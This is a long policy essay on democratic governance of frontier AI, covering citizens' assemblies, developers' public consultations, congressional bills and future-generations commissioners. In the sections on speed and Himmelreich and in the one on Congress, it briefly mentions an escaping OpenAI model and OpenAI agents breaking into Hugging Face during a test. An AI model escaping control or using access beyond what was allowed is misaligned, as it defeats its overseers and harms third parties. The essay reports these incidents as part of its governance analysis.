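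In November 2025 Stanford held a forum with six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, for 503 people from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. The lab's summary gives no figures for how much participants' views changed.

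*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on Colorado's AI law that the same lab had run the month before. The questions in all these exercises were fairly different from the decisions where preferences are hardest to combine.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum, October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | How chatbots treat users and their data | Product features |
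| Meta forum, October 2024 | 887 in five countries | Personalised AI agents | Product features |
| Colorado law poll, October 2025 | 254 in the United States | Algorithms that make decisions about people | State law |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 in two countries | What agents may do, and with what safeguards | Product features |
| Snohomish assembly, May and June 2026 | 40 selected, 29 finished | A county's use of AI | Local use |

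A few of the product questions come close to frontier AI decisions. One, whether a chatbot must tell people that it is a machine, is about how a model should behave. But nobody in these exercises had to decide whether to train, release, restrict or delay a frontier model. The exercises are good evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly for a weekend, but weaker evidence that they could judge the results of a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

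*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a hundred randomly selected Americans choose three constitutions for frontier AI models. To be eligible for federal contracts, a company would have to train its models on one of these three constitutions. The members would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. The candidate constitutions would come from developers, research groups and large public petitions. The members' task would be less demanding than that of the Snohomish residents, because they would choose among finished texts rather than write their own.

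### Deliberation and cyclic majorities

List (2017) observes in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* that political theorists have long held that democracy needs informed discussion as well as voting, while formal theorists have concentrated on how to combine preferences. Both concerns bear on the problem of cycles. In the earlier example, 40 people favoured full release, 25 restricted release and 35 delay. The 35 who favoured delay ranked restricted release last because they feared it would favour a privileged few.

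The other 65 could order the options by availability, from full release to restricted release to delay. As with the risk thresholds, each of them liked an option less the further it was from their favourite, a pattern theorists call single-peaked preferences. The 35 did not have single-peaked preferences on this ordering, because they disliked restricted release, the middle option, most.

Suppose everyone hears evidence about who would get access under the restrictions, and 26 of the 35 decide that what matters is how widely the model is available. They still want a delay most, but restricted release becomes their second choice. Restricted release now beats full release by 51 to 49 and still beats delay by 65 to 35, which removes the cycle. Nobody has changed their first choice, and the other nine still see the matter differently. Deliberation can therefore help even if it leaves people far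 from a consensus, provided enough of them agree on which issue matters.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) was the first paper to test this idea on real data, from deliberative polls. It measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit one common line. In the release example, that share would rise from 75 per cent, on a line with full release in the middle, to 91 per cent. In the polls, the share also tended to rise after deliberation, and it rose more on low-profile issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Growing agreement about the best option did not fully explain the increase.

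This is encouraging for technical questions that few people have considered, such as how to set a risk threshold. Deliberation may help less with well-known disputes. Computer simulations suggest that it can create cycles instead of removing them when people are strongly biased towards their own opinions. It may also be unrealistic to expect people to agree on a single line. Someone who fears concentrated power more than accidents has a serious objection, which an assembly would lose if it persuaded them to treat the release decision purely as a question of availability.

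### Confident speakers and narrow agendas

The political scientist Lynn Sanders made the best-known criticism of such bodies in *Against Deliberation* (1997). Sanders argued that a demand for calm, reasoned argument favours people who know how to sound reasonable and whom others already tend to believe. In studies of American juries, men and people with higher-status jobs tended to talk more and to become forepersons more often. Sanders thought that people should also be able to offer testimony, an account of their own situation that need not be an argument. The danger is clear in an assembly on AI such as Snohomish's, whose members included AI professionals and people who arrived unsure what a large language model was.

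Organisers can reduce this problem. In Snohomish, members first wrote down an idea and shared it with one other person before facing a table, and the acted scenes let them draw on experience, much as Sanders wanted. Stanford's online platform controls the queue of speakers and prompts people who haven't spoken. An anonymous vote lets people disagree with the loudest person in the room without doing so openly. These measures don't guarantee that people listen to everyone equally, but the experts did not simply persuade everyone else. A software engineer in Snohomish told KNKX that the discussions had made him think more about social effects, while a self-described Luddite who had hoped to stop everything came to see the value of AI translation. In Meta's 2023 forum, the gaps in opinion between chatbot users and non-users generally narrowed because both groups changed their views.

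The charge that whoever writes the agenda and the briefing controls the result is harder to answer. After the 2023 forum, more participants in every country thought AI had a positive impact, and the American figure rose from 50 to 54 per cent. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, similarly found that people became more supportive of AI in parole, welfare and refugee decisions after learning about these uses. Perhaps people think better of AI when they understand it, or perhaps the briefings were too favourable to it. Meta's control group had neither the briefing nor the discussion, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

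Outside experts vetted the materials for Meta's 2023 forum, and independent groups vetted those for the 2025 forum. Vetting can make a briefing fairer, but it can't add a question the organisers left out. The 2023 proposals concerned how chatbots should treat users, so a participant who thought Meta should not build a stronger model had no proposal to support. In Snohomish, some members complained that facilitators kept steering them away from the environmental impact of data centres. Civic Genius replied that it had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls. After some argument, the organisers let these members add environmental proposals as an appendix.

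Members also never heard from the county staff they were writing rules for, because the county executive had kept employees away to protect the assembly's independence. An assembly on frontier AI would have a harder version of this problem, because many of the people who understand an unreleased model best work for its developer. Members would be ignorant without their help, but relying on them would give the company a large say in the briefing. Letting members call their own witnesses and add items to the agenda would help, though both take time.

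### Small samples and everyone outside the room

If organisers fill 40 seats by a simple lottery, there is about a two-in-three chance that a group making up 1 per cent of the population will have no member. With 503 seats, the chance is less than 1 per cent. Stratification can guarantee places for some small groups, but only those the organisers thought of, and 40 people cannot include every group that a frontier model might harm.

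Chance affects majorities too. Suppose 60 per cent of the public favours a delay and organisers draw 29 people at random. If discussion changes nobody's mind, there is about a 14 per cent chance that most of the assembly will oppose the delay. With an 80 per cent threshold, a proposal that splits the public evenly would pass by luck only about three times in 10,000, but popular proposals would fail more often. A larger body would reduce both errors, but hundreds of people would find it much harder to write a joint text, which is one reason to use a deliberative poll alongside an assembly.

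People chosen by lottery can decline to attend. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people for Meta's 2023 forum. A third were interested, and about 9 per cent of those interviewed took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education, but this can't correct for differences in curiosity. Around 60 per cent of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, probably a much higher share than in the general population. The control group doesn't solve this problem, because its members had also said they were interested. Pay and childcare bring in some people who would otherwise stay away, and a lottery with a low response rate is still likely to be more representative than an open meeting.

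Even a perfect sample would leave almost everyone out of the assembly. People who have not studied the subject as its members did may see only that a few dozen strangers reached a conclusion they dislike. Supporters can answer that everyone had a chance of selection and that the assembly can publish its evidence and reasons, but neither obliges an outsider to agree. A public vote afterwards is a stronger answer. Landemore and colleagues point out that Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to successful referendums and changes to the constitution. A referendum would be far too slow for most release decisions, but it could approve a threshold or a standing body in advance.

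People are also less likely to respect an exercise that changes nothing. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues (2025) warn that online consultation can generate plenty of activity without real influence. They point to Paris's permanent citizens' assembly, whose members draft policy with legislators, as a better model. After its 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the results, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Snohomish's members presented their report to the county council on 8 July 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Councillors had said they would consider turning the recommendations into law but were under no obligation to do so, and some members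 had gone home doubting the county would take them seriously.

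## The case for developers and elected governments deciding after consultation

Snohomish County's councillors kept the final decision on their assembly's recommendations. There is a good case for this, because voters elected the councillors and can remove them, while the 29 residents who finished the assembly are accountable to nobody after it ends. Some people would make frontier AI decisions the same way, with developers and elected governments consulting the public and then deciding for themselves.

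### Knowledge, secrecy and speed

Anthropic's specialists needed almost a week of tests to settle their worries about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and biological weapons. Few people outside the field could have judged the results, and a citizens' assembly would have relied on the same specialists to brief it.

Some of the evidence also has to stay secret. A detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could help somebody build one, and a list of weaknesses in a developer's security could help thieves. Members of an assembly could promise confidentiality, as officials do, but then they could not fully explain their decision to everyone else, and explaining it is much of the reason to have an assembly.

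Speed is another argument for having developers and elected governments decide. OpenAI's staff had to deal with an escaping model within hours, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it can act as fast as a company when it has to.

Elected governments also have a claim to decide that companies and assemblies lack, because they already represent the public, can compel a company to hand over evidence, and have to weigh AI against everything else voters care about. An assembly on AI considers only one subject and doesn't have to find the money for its proposals.

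None of this makes experts better than other people at choosing values. A test can show how often a model exceeds its instructions, but not how much delay users should put up with to protect strangers. On this view, the public should give its views on such trade-offs, and someone accountable should combine them with the technical evidence.

### Himmelreich's argument

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call to involve more people, more directly, in more decisions about AI, which he thinks rests on weak grounds. People can demand a democratic say over an institution that coerces them, pervades their lives or organises their cooperation. A state does all of these things, but he argues that an AI system on its own does none of them.

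He also argues that wide participation would duplicate existing governance and use up resources, which leads to injustices. It would create its own moral oversights, because a popular process can miss things too. He doubts that participation is the right remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

He proposes instead that democratic institutions settle general matters, such as standards of performance, and that experts settle detailed ones, such as which data to train a model on. He also concludes that the administrators and executives who carry out collective decisions should work more democratically.

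The first objection, that AI systems do not pervade people's lives, has weakened since 2022, at least for frontier models. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The strength of the complaint about duplication depends on the country. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but Congress has not passed one, so there is little to duplicate at the federal level.

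The division of labour is hard to apply because technical details can involve value judgements. OpenAI's trade-off between a model that keeps to its instructions and one that doesn't give up too easily affects how much risk strangers bear, but no legislature would write a clause about such a detail. If experts settle every detail like this, they will also make many of the value judgements.

Lin (2024), in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, replies that Himmelreich considers only direct and broad participation, and not other forms of democratic control such as existing democratic institutions and representative deliberation. A citizens' assembly of 40 people needs far fewer resources than a national vote, so the objection that participation takes too many resources is weaker against it. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing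 AI for the Wrong Reasons*, describe eight sceptical arguments as plausible misconceptions, though they accept that democratisation may have drawbacks. A piece published by Publix, a German journalism organisation, responds to the argument from expertise that good collective decisions also need people who speak for the public interest, and that companies may present a political decision as a purely technical one.

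Some philosophers share Himmelreich's concern about the burdens of direct participation but not the rest of his argument. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* supports indirect democratic oversight because direct participation could be slow and expensive and would burden participants. It adds that AI might reduce these burdens by making it easier for people to deliberate and contest decisions. How well indirect oversight works therefore depends partly on how well companies and governments consult.

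### What companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, which used the views of about 1,000 Americans to write an alternative to Claude's constitution. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

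The software grouped people who voted alike and found two groups. The researchers removed duplicate and unusable statements, kept the remaining ones that had enough support in both groups, and reworded them as training principles. Requiring support from both groups prevents the larger one from outvoting the smaller. But it also leaves out the issues they disagree about, where a developer most needs guidance.

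Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, including age and disability. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore takes the result as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. That may be right, although experts who had stressed impartiality might have produced the same improvement. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the experiment to Claude 3's constitution.

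OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to build prototypes for consulting the public, through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never approached the scale OpenAI's reach could support. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams and found that the project rested on several shared but rarely stated assumptions. They would like to see other kinds of participation, perhaps organised outside the technology industry. Their article opens with a participant's view that someone considering an abortion needs help from people "who will not push you into anything". That view is useful for deciding how a chatbot should respond, but it has little bearing on whether to release the chatbot.

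Two years later, the company made its first attempt to incorporate public views into its rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the rankings. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

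Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, but random rankings would score 50 per cent if OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers. They agreed most on honesty, humility and fairness, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which may partly explain the agreement. The participants never saw the Model Spec, so they could not object to a rule that no prompt tested.

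OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that participants wanted a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but a researcher can't read the responses of a million people.

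OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, including clarifications of rules that people had found ambiguous, and postponed or rejected others, notably those on tailored political content and erotica for adults. Reviewers considered risks that no participant could have seen in a single conversation, such as the use of a permissive rule for mass manipulation. This is good evidence for leaving the decision with the developer. However, OpenAI did not go back to the participants to ask whether the final proposals matched what they meant, or whether the reasons for refusing the others had changed their minds.

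### Global surveys and interviews

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs regular consultations that do not belong to any one developer. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes online answering questions and responding to other people's views, according to the project's *Global Dialogues*. Companies, governments and charities can submit questions. The project's *Democracy and AI* reports that it held six rounds in 2025 with more than 10,000 people from over 70 countries. If each round had covered 70 countries evenly, it would have included about 24 people from each, enough for a rough global picture but not for a national one.

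The results complicate the case for leaving decisions with developers and governments. The project's research director, Zarinah Agnew, reports that about 57 per cent of people trusted AI chatbots but only 35 per cent trusted the companies that make them. About 37 per cent thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. In the project's annual review, 58 per cent thought AI could do better than their local elected representatives. The difference may reflect the wording or the survey round, and a developer quoting public opinion could choose either figure.

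According to the review, organisations including Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to question their assumptions and plan their model tests. In a related exercise, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias in AI. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with more than 70 per cent agreement across the political groups. A developer can run a test like this on every new model, so the public's answers remain useful when the developer has to decide quickly on a release.

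In the largest exercise, which took a week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Landemore cites this as proof that consultation can be fast, and it does weaken the argument that the public is always too slow. But preparing good questions and interpreting the answers take longer. Everyone interviewed was also already a user, and people who avoid AI or have lost their jobs to it might well have had different hopes.

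An AI summary of the answers could also easily lose a minority's view. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, were sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society, and tended to flatten moral differences.

| Exercise | Who set the questions | Who combined the answers | Who could refuse the result |
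|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project; participants added statements | Polis software, then the researchers | Anthropic |
| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | OpenAI and the ten teams | Each team, by its own method | OpenAI |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers and models | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | The Collective Intelligence Project and its partners | The Collective Intelligence Project | Each organisation that used the results |
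| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

A company that can refuse any result will most readily accept the changes that require the least sacrifice. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a change to a rule that ranks higher in its hierarchy, so the public has more influence over the default tone of an answer than over the absolute limits. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that companies could gain by handing some decisions over to democratic processes, because this would harm them less than late regulation, a forced break-up or a collapse of public trust. None of the five exercises tested this argument, since no company gave up its right to refuse.

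### Who wrote the current rules

Public influence on the companies' rules has been uneven. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, more than two years after its experiment with public input. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with help from the model and a handful of outside experts. Neither Claude's users nor the wider public took part.

OpenAI's process is more open, though mainly to its own employees. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that people from several departments approve the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. The company says many changes since 2024 came from public feedback, including online forms, published criticism and its consultations. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that pilot studies with around 1,000 people informed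 some of that February's changes, but concedes that the studies did not yet represent broad opinion. The August survey led to more changes. However, nothing obliged the company to keep these changes when it reorganised the document in October 2026, and the clearest evidence of public influence comes from earlier versions.

### The bills in Congress

Laws could limit the companies' discretion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

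| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

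The FRONTIER Act has changed since Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. The July version would have created an under secretary to license the independent assessors. The commerce secretary could have suspended a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would also have stopped states from adding certain obligations. Trahan's November outline would let states keep stronger protections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

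The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Evaluators would test a model before internal use as well as before release, which matters because unreleased models caused many of the known incidents. The government could also require a set level of human oversight, which would let it effectively ban fully automated AI research. Emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the pace of AI.

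All three bills would leave the important decisions to appointed officials. Hashim and colleagues describe roles for regulators, evaluators and companies, but no citizens' panel or public vote. People would influence the officials mainly by electing the president and Congress, and by submitting the comments that federal agencies must normally invite on proposed rules. One of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, Don Beyer, is seeking input on the text from "experts and safety leaders", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A regulator could easily consult more widely, for instance by commissioning a deliberative poll before setting a risk threshold. That would fit Himmelreich's wish for more democratic administration.

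A less developed proposal would put public representatives inside the companies. Pramila Jayapal's framework, which she has not introduced as a bill, would require each AI company's board to include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would also need approval from Congress, and a new approval every ten years. As board members, the representatives could see confidential evidence and take part in quick decisions, which answers two of the main objections to involving outsiders, but two seats would not give them a majority on most boards.

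### How well elections carry the public's views

Legislators are not much faster than assemblies. Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft in June 2026 and split it into 11 bills, each sent to the committee that covers its subject. Those that went to the House science committee cleared it that summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. Saxena reports that Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" at a broadband industry conference. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that the next Congress will struggle with the same mismatch between slow lawmaking and fast technology. Speed is therefore a much stronger argument for letting companies and the executive branch decide than for letting elected legislatures decide.

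Lawmakers can also write bills that don't cover the risks they want to address. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Better technical advice might have closed this gap, and much of the relevant expertise is at the companies.

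Elections show that people care about AI, but it is much harder to tell from them what people want. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Some of those voters may have been worried about superintelligence and others about electricity bills, and each had one vote to cover AI, taxes, healthcare and every other issue.

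Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's outline for legislation includes government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that the country should instead ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Voters who wanted something in between could not express that preference on the ballot. People in other countries, children and future generations had no vote.

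## The case for separate representatives of future generations

People who will be born in 2060 cannot vote, complain or protest before somebody decides whether to release a model in 2026. Often this won't matter much, because they can reverse a bad decision once they are adults. But they won't be able to recall a model whose weights a company has published, or vote out a government that has used AI to make itself permanent. The argument for separate representatives is strongest for decisions like these, which take away a choice that later people might want to make themselves.

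The bodies that currently make decisions about AI answer to people alive today. A legislator who slows AI for the sake of people in 2060 faces the political consequences at the next election, and a company's shareholders may sell long before anyone knows whether its caution was worthwhile. Members of a citizens' assembly don't face these pressures, but they might reasonably think first of their own jobs and illnesses.

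The philosophers John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, trace the neglect of future generations to gaps in knowledge, motivation and institutions. An official may not know what a policy will do in 50 years, may know and not care, or may care and still lose office for acting on that concern. John and MacAskill expect future people to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. A reader who doubts that figure, or would not count all those people equally, could still think future generations need some voice.

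Reformers have suggested three ways to give future generations separate representatives. A guardian is an official who speaks for future people, usually with powers to see documents, hold inquiries or delay decisions. Reserved seats in parliament, or a whole chamber, would give their representatives votes. The cheapest method is to ask living people to join a discussion as if they belonged to a later generation. Several countries have tried guardians and researchers have tested these discussions, but a chamber for future generations is still a proposal.

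### How the existing offices have fared

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created an unusually strong commissioner for future generations in 2001. The Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), which reproduces the law, lists technology among the commissioner's subjects. The Knesset had to send him every bill, and committees had to invite him to discuss any he thought important for future generations and give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. A summary of that opinion then went to the whole parliament with the bill. He could also demand information from any body the state comptroller inspected, unless a minister thought disclosure would endanger security, foreign relations or public safety.

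The right to reasonable time was in effect a power of delay. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) reports that the only commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, rarely used it, and then only behind the scenes, because delay risked antagonising everyone. Even so, the office lasted only one five-year term. Legislators disliked its cost and thought it had too much authority to interfere in their work.

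Copying this law would not be enough for frontier AI. The right to information covered only public bodies, so it would not apply to private developers, and a minister could use the security exception to withhold much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities. A right to reasonable time would be more useful, provided it applied to companies' decisions as well as to bills.

Sándor Fülöp became Hungary's first ombudsman for future generations in 2008, leading an independent office with some power to halt harmful acts. In January 2012 a new law merged the ombudsmen's offices and made him a deputy, which left him with a staff of four, according to the research project Converge. He resigned that year because of the changes, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, published by Hungary's Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The deputy post still exists, and under *Act CXI of 2011* the chief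 commissioner must either start certain proceedings the deputy proposes or explain the refusal to Parliament.

John and MacAskill take Israel and Hungary as signs that guardians with a veto or similar power are, for now, too partisan to survive an election. Neither case fully supports this. In Israel, Shoham could delay a bill but not veto it. In Hungary, the merger also ended the minorities ombudsman's independence, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *HHC Assessment of Hungarian NHRI 2024* (2024) describes the merger as an early stage in the government's capture of the state. A government determined to remove every kind of check would probably have weakened a guardian with less power too.

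Wales gave its representative of future generations weaker powers. Under a 2015 act, the Welsh Government appoints a Future Generations Commissioner for seven years. The commissioner can advise public bodies and review how they consider the long term, but cannot overturn their decisions or intervene in planning cases, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Meet the Commissioner*. A body under review must respond to the recommendations but can decline to follow them if it has a good reason.

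*Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found that commissioners had used this power only twice in ten years. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, carried out both reviews and told the committee that the threat of one had sometimes been enough. The committee concluded that progress under the act had been slow and mixed. It wanted the commissioner to be able to start legal challenges, and suggested that the Senedd, rather than the government, should appoint and fund the office. The government's control of the budget was already a practical problem, because a change in accounting rules had stopped the commissioner from saving money for reviews.

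The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports that all 13 of the local boards that coordinate Welsh public services are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the commissioner's 2025 report. But an assessment is only a first step, and people who gave their views to the committee complained that the act had done little about housing or polluted rivers.

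Finland gave the task to legislators. Its parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. The committee's 17 members study long-term questions, including new technology, and reply to the report on the future that each government produces. They don't normally handle bills. As ordinary members of parliament, they are less likely than an outsider to annoy their colleagues, but they have to win the same elections.

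| Office | Main powers | Who serves, and for how long | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | See every bill, demand information, take time to prepare opinions | One commissioner, five years | Ended after one term |
| Hungary's ombudsman | Investigate complaints, halt some acts | One ombudsman, six years | Became a deputy in 2012 |
| Wales's commissioner | Advise, review and recommend | One commissioner, seven years | Still in place; legislators want stronger powers |
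| Finland's committee | Study long-term questions, reply to the government's report | 17 legislators, one parliamentary term | Permanent since 2000 |

The United Nations General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) says the Welsh act helped bring it about. The declaration commits governments to consider future generations, but it is not legally binding, and nobody could use it to stop a training run. The UN has also created a special envoy for future generations, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* (2026).

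### Research bodies, futures assemblies and a second chamber

John and MacAskill would start with three modest reforms. Governments would set up independent research institutes to report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. Governments would also create permanent futures assemblies of 50 to 250 people, chosen by lottery for terms of about two years, to advise on behalf of future generations. The members would earn roughly a legislator's salary, choose their own subjects and call their own experts. Any bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would need a posterity impact statement, modelled on the environmental assessments many countries already require.

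The statement would discount future benefits and harms only for uncertainty about whether they would happen, not for how far off they were. A court or a minority of legislators might have the right to demand a statement. In a stricter version, the bill's sponsors would pay an insurance premium to cover the damage they expected the bill to do.

This reform is probably the easiest to adapt to frontier AI. A regulator like the one proposed in Congress could require a developer to publish such a statement before a release, listing the effects that would be hard to reverse. Someone independent of the developer would need to check it.

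John and MacAskill prefer modest bodies for now, partly because they think later governments are less likely to abolish them. Their own example of a successful research body, the US Office of Technology Assessment, gives some reason to doubt this. The office produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995, and 91 per cent of congressional staff in one survey rated its reports useful or very useful. Congress closed it even though it had no power over legislation.

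Their most ambitious idea is an upper house devoted entirely to future generations. Every law would need approval from both this house and a lower house that looked after the interests of people alive now. A lottery would choose the upper house's members, some of them from among qualified experts. The upper house and an independent research institute would together set measurable long-term targets, and members would have to justify their actions by those targets.

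Members would also receive a pension whose value would be set decades later, either by officials, according to how well the chamber had met its targets, or by the chamber of that time, according to what it thought its predecessors deserved. In the second version, each chamber would know that a later one would judge how fairly it had treated its predecessor, which could extend the incentive over many generations.

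The pension would reward members for avoiding gradual harms such as debt or pollution. It would do less to prevent the worst outcomes of frontier AI, because the chamber would not survive a large enough catastrophe and so could not cut members' pensions afterward. Members might also aim for whatever the targets measured. John and MacAskill call the proposal speculative and think it would need a culture more concerned with the long term than any modern country has.

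### Two experiments with imaginary generations

Separate representatives may be unnecessary if most living people already care about their successors and the rules let them act on it. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested this with a game. Successive groups of five people each stood for a generation. The first group had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance of another.

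When players decided individually, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only four still had a full pool, falling to two in the third generation and none in the fourth. In another 20 games, players voted on how much each should take, and everyone received the median amount. All 20 pools survived in every generation. The share of players choosing 10 units or less also rose to 88 per cent.

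Much of the difference comes from how many cooperators each group is likely to have. If 68 per cent of people cooperate and groups form at random, about 81 per cent of groups will have at least three cooperators, enough to keep the median at 10 or below, but only about 15 per cent will have five. Voting also reassures people who are willing to hold back if others do.

The result was fairly robust. When Hauser and colleagues cut the chance of another generation by ten percentage points, a pool's chance of survival fell by about five points. When they lowered the amount a group could safely take by ten units, the pool's chance of survival fell by about 15 points. Letting two of the five players ignore the vote had a much larger effect. In simulations based on the players' choices, only 1.5 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound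 everyone.

An agreement to slow AI development could fail in the same way if it bound only three of the five leading developers. The game was easier than the real problem because its players knew exactly how much they could safely take, and nobody knows the equivalent limit for frontier AI. No one in the game spoke for later generations, so it is better evidence for binding collective decisions than for separate representatives.

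Kamijo and colleagues tested a representative directly. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* describes their study as the first to show that such a role could make decisions fairer between generations. They arranged 180 Japanese students in 12 chains of five groups, with three students in each group. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money to share. The first group could take 3,600 yen, which would reduce both of the next group's options by 900 yen, or take 2,700 yen and leave the next group the same choice. If every group chose the larger sum, the third group would get only 1,800 yen.

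In seven of the chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups, though that person's pay still depended on what the present group chose and how it divided the money. The sustainable option was chosen by 21 of the 35 groups with a representative (60 per cent), compared with 7 of the 25 groups without one (28 per cent).

The representatives seem to have persuaded some of the others. By the end of the discussion, 54 per cent of the other members of their groups favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of people in groups without a representative. Having a representative made little difference in groups where all three members were already inclined to share. About half of those groups chose the sustainable option with or without one. Having a representative made more difference in the other groups. However, 10 of the 33 representatives whose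 final view was clear favoured taking more money now.

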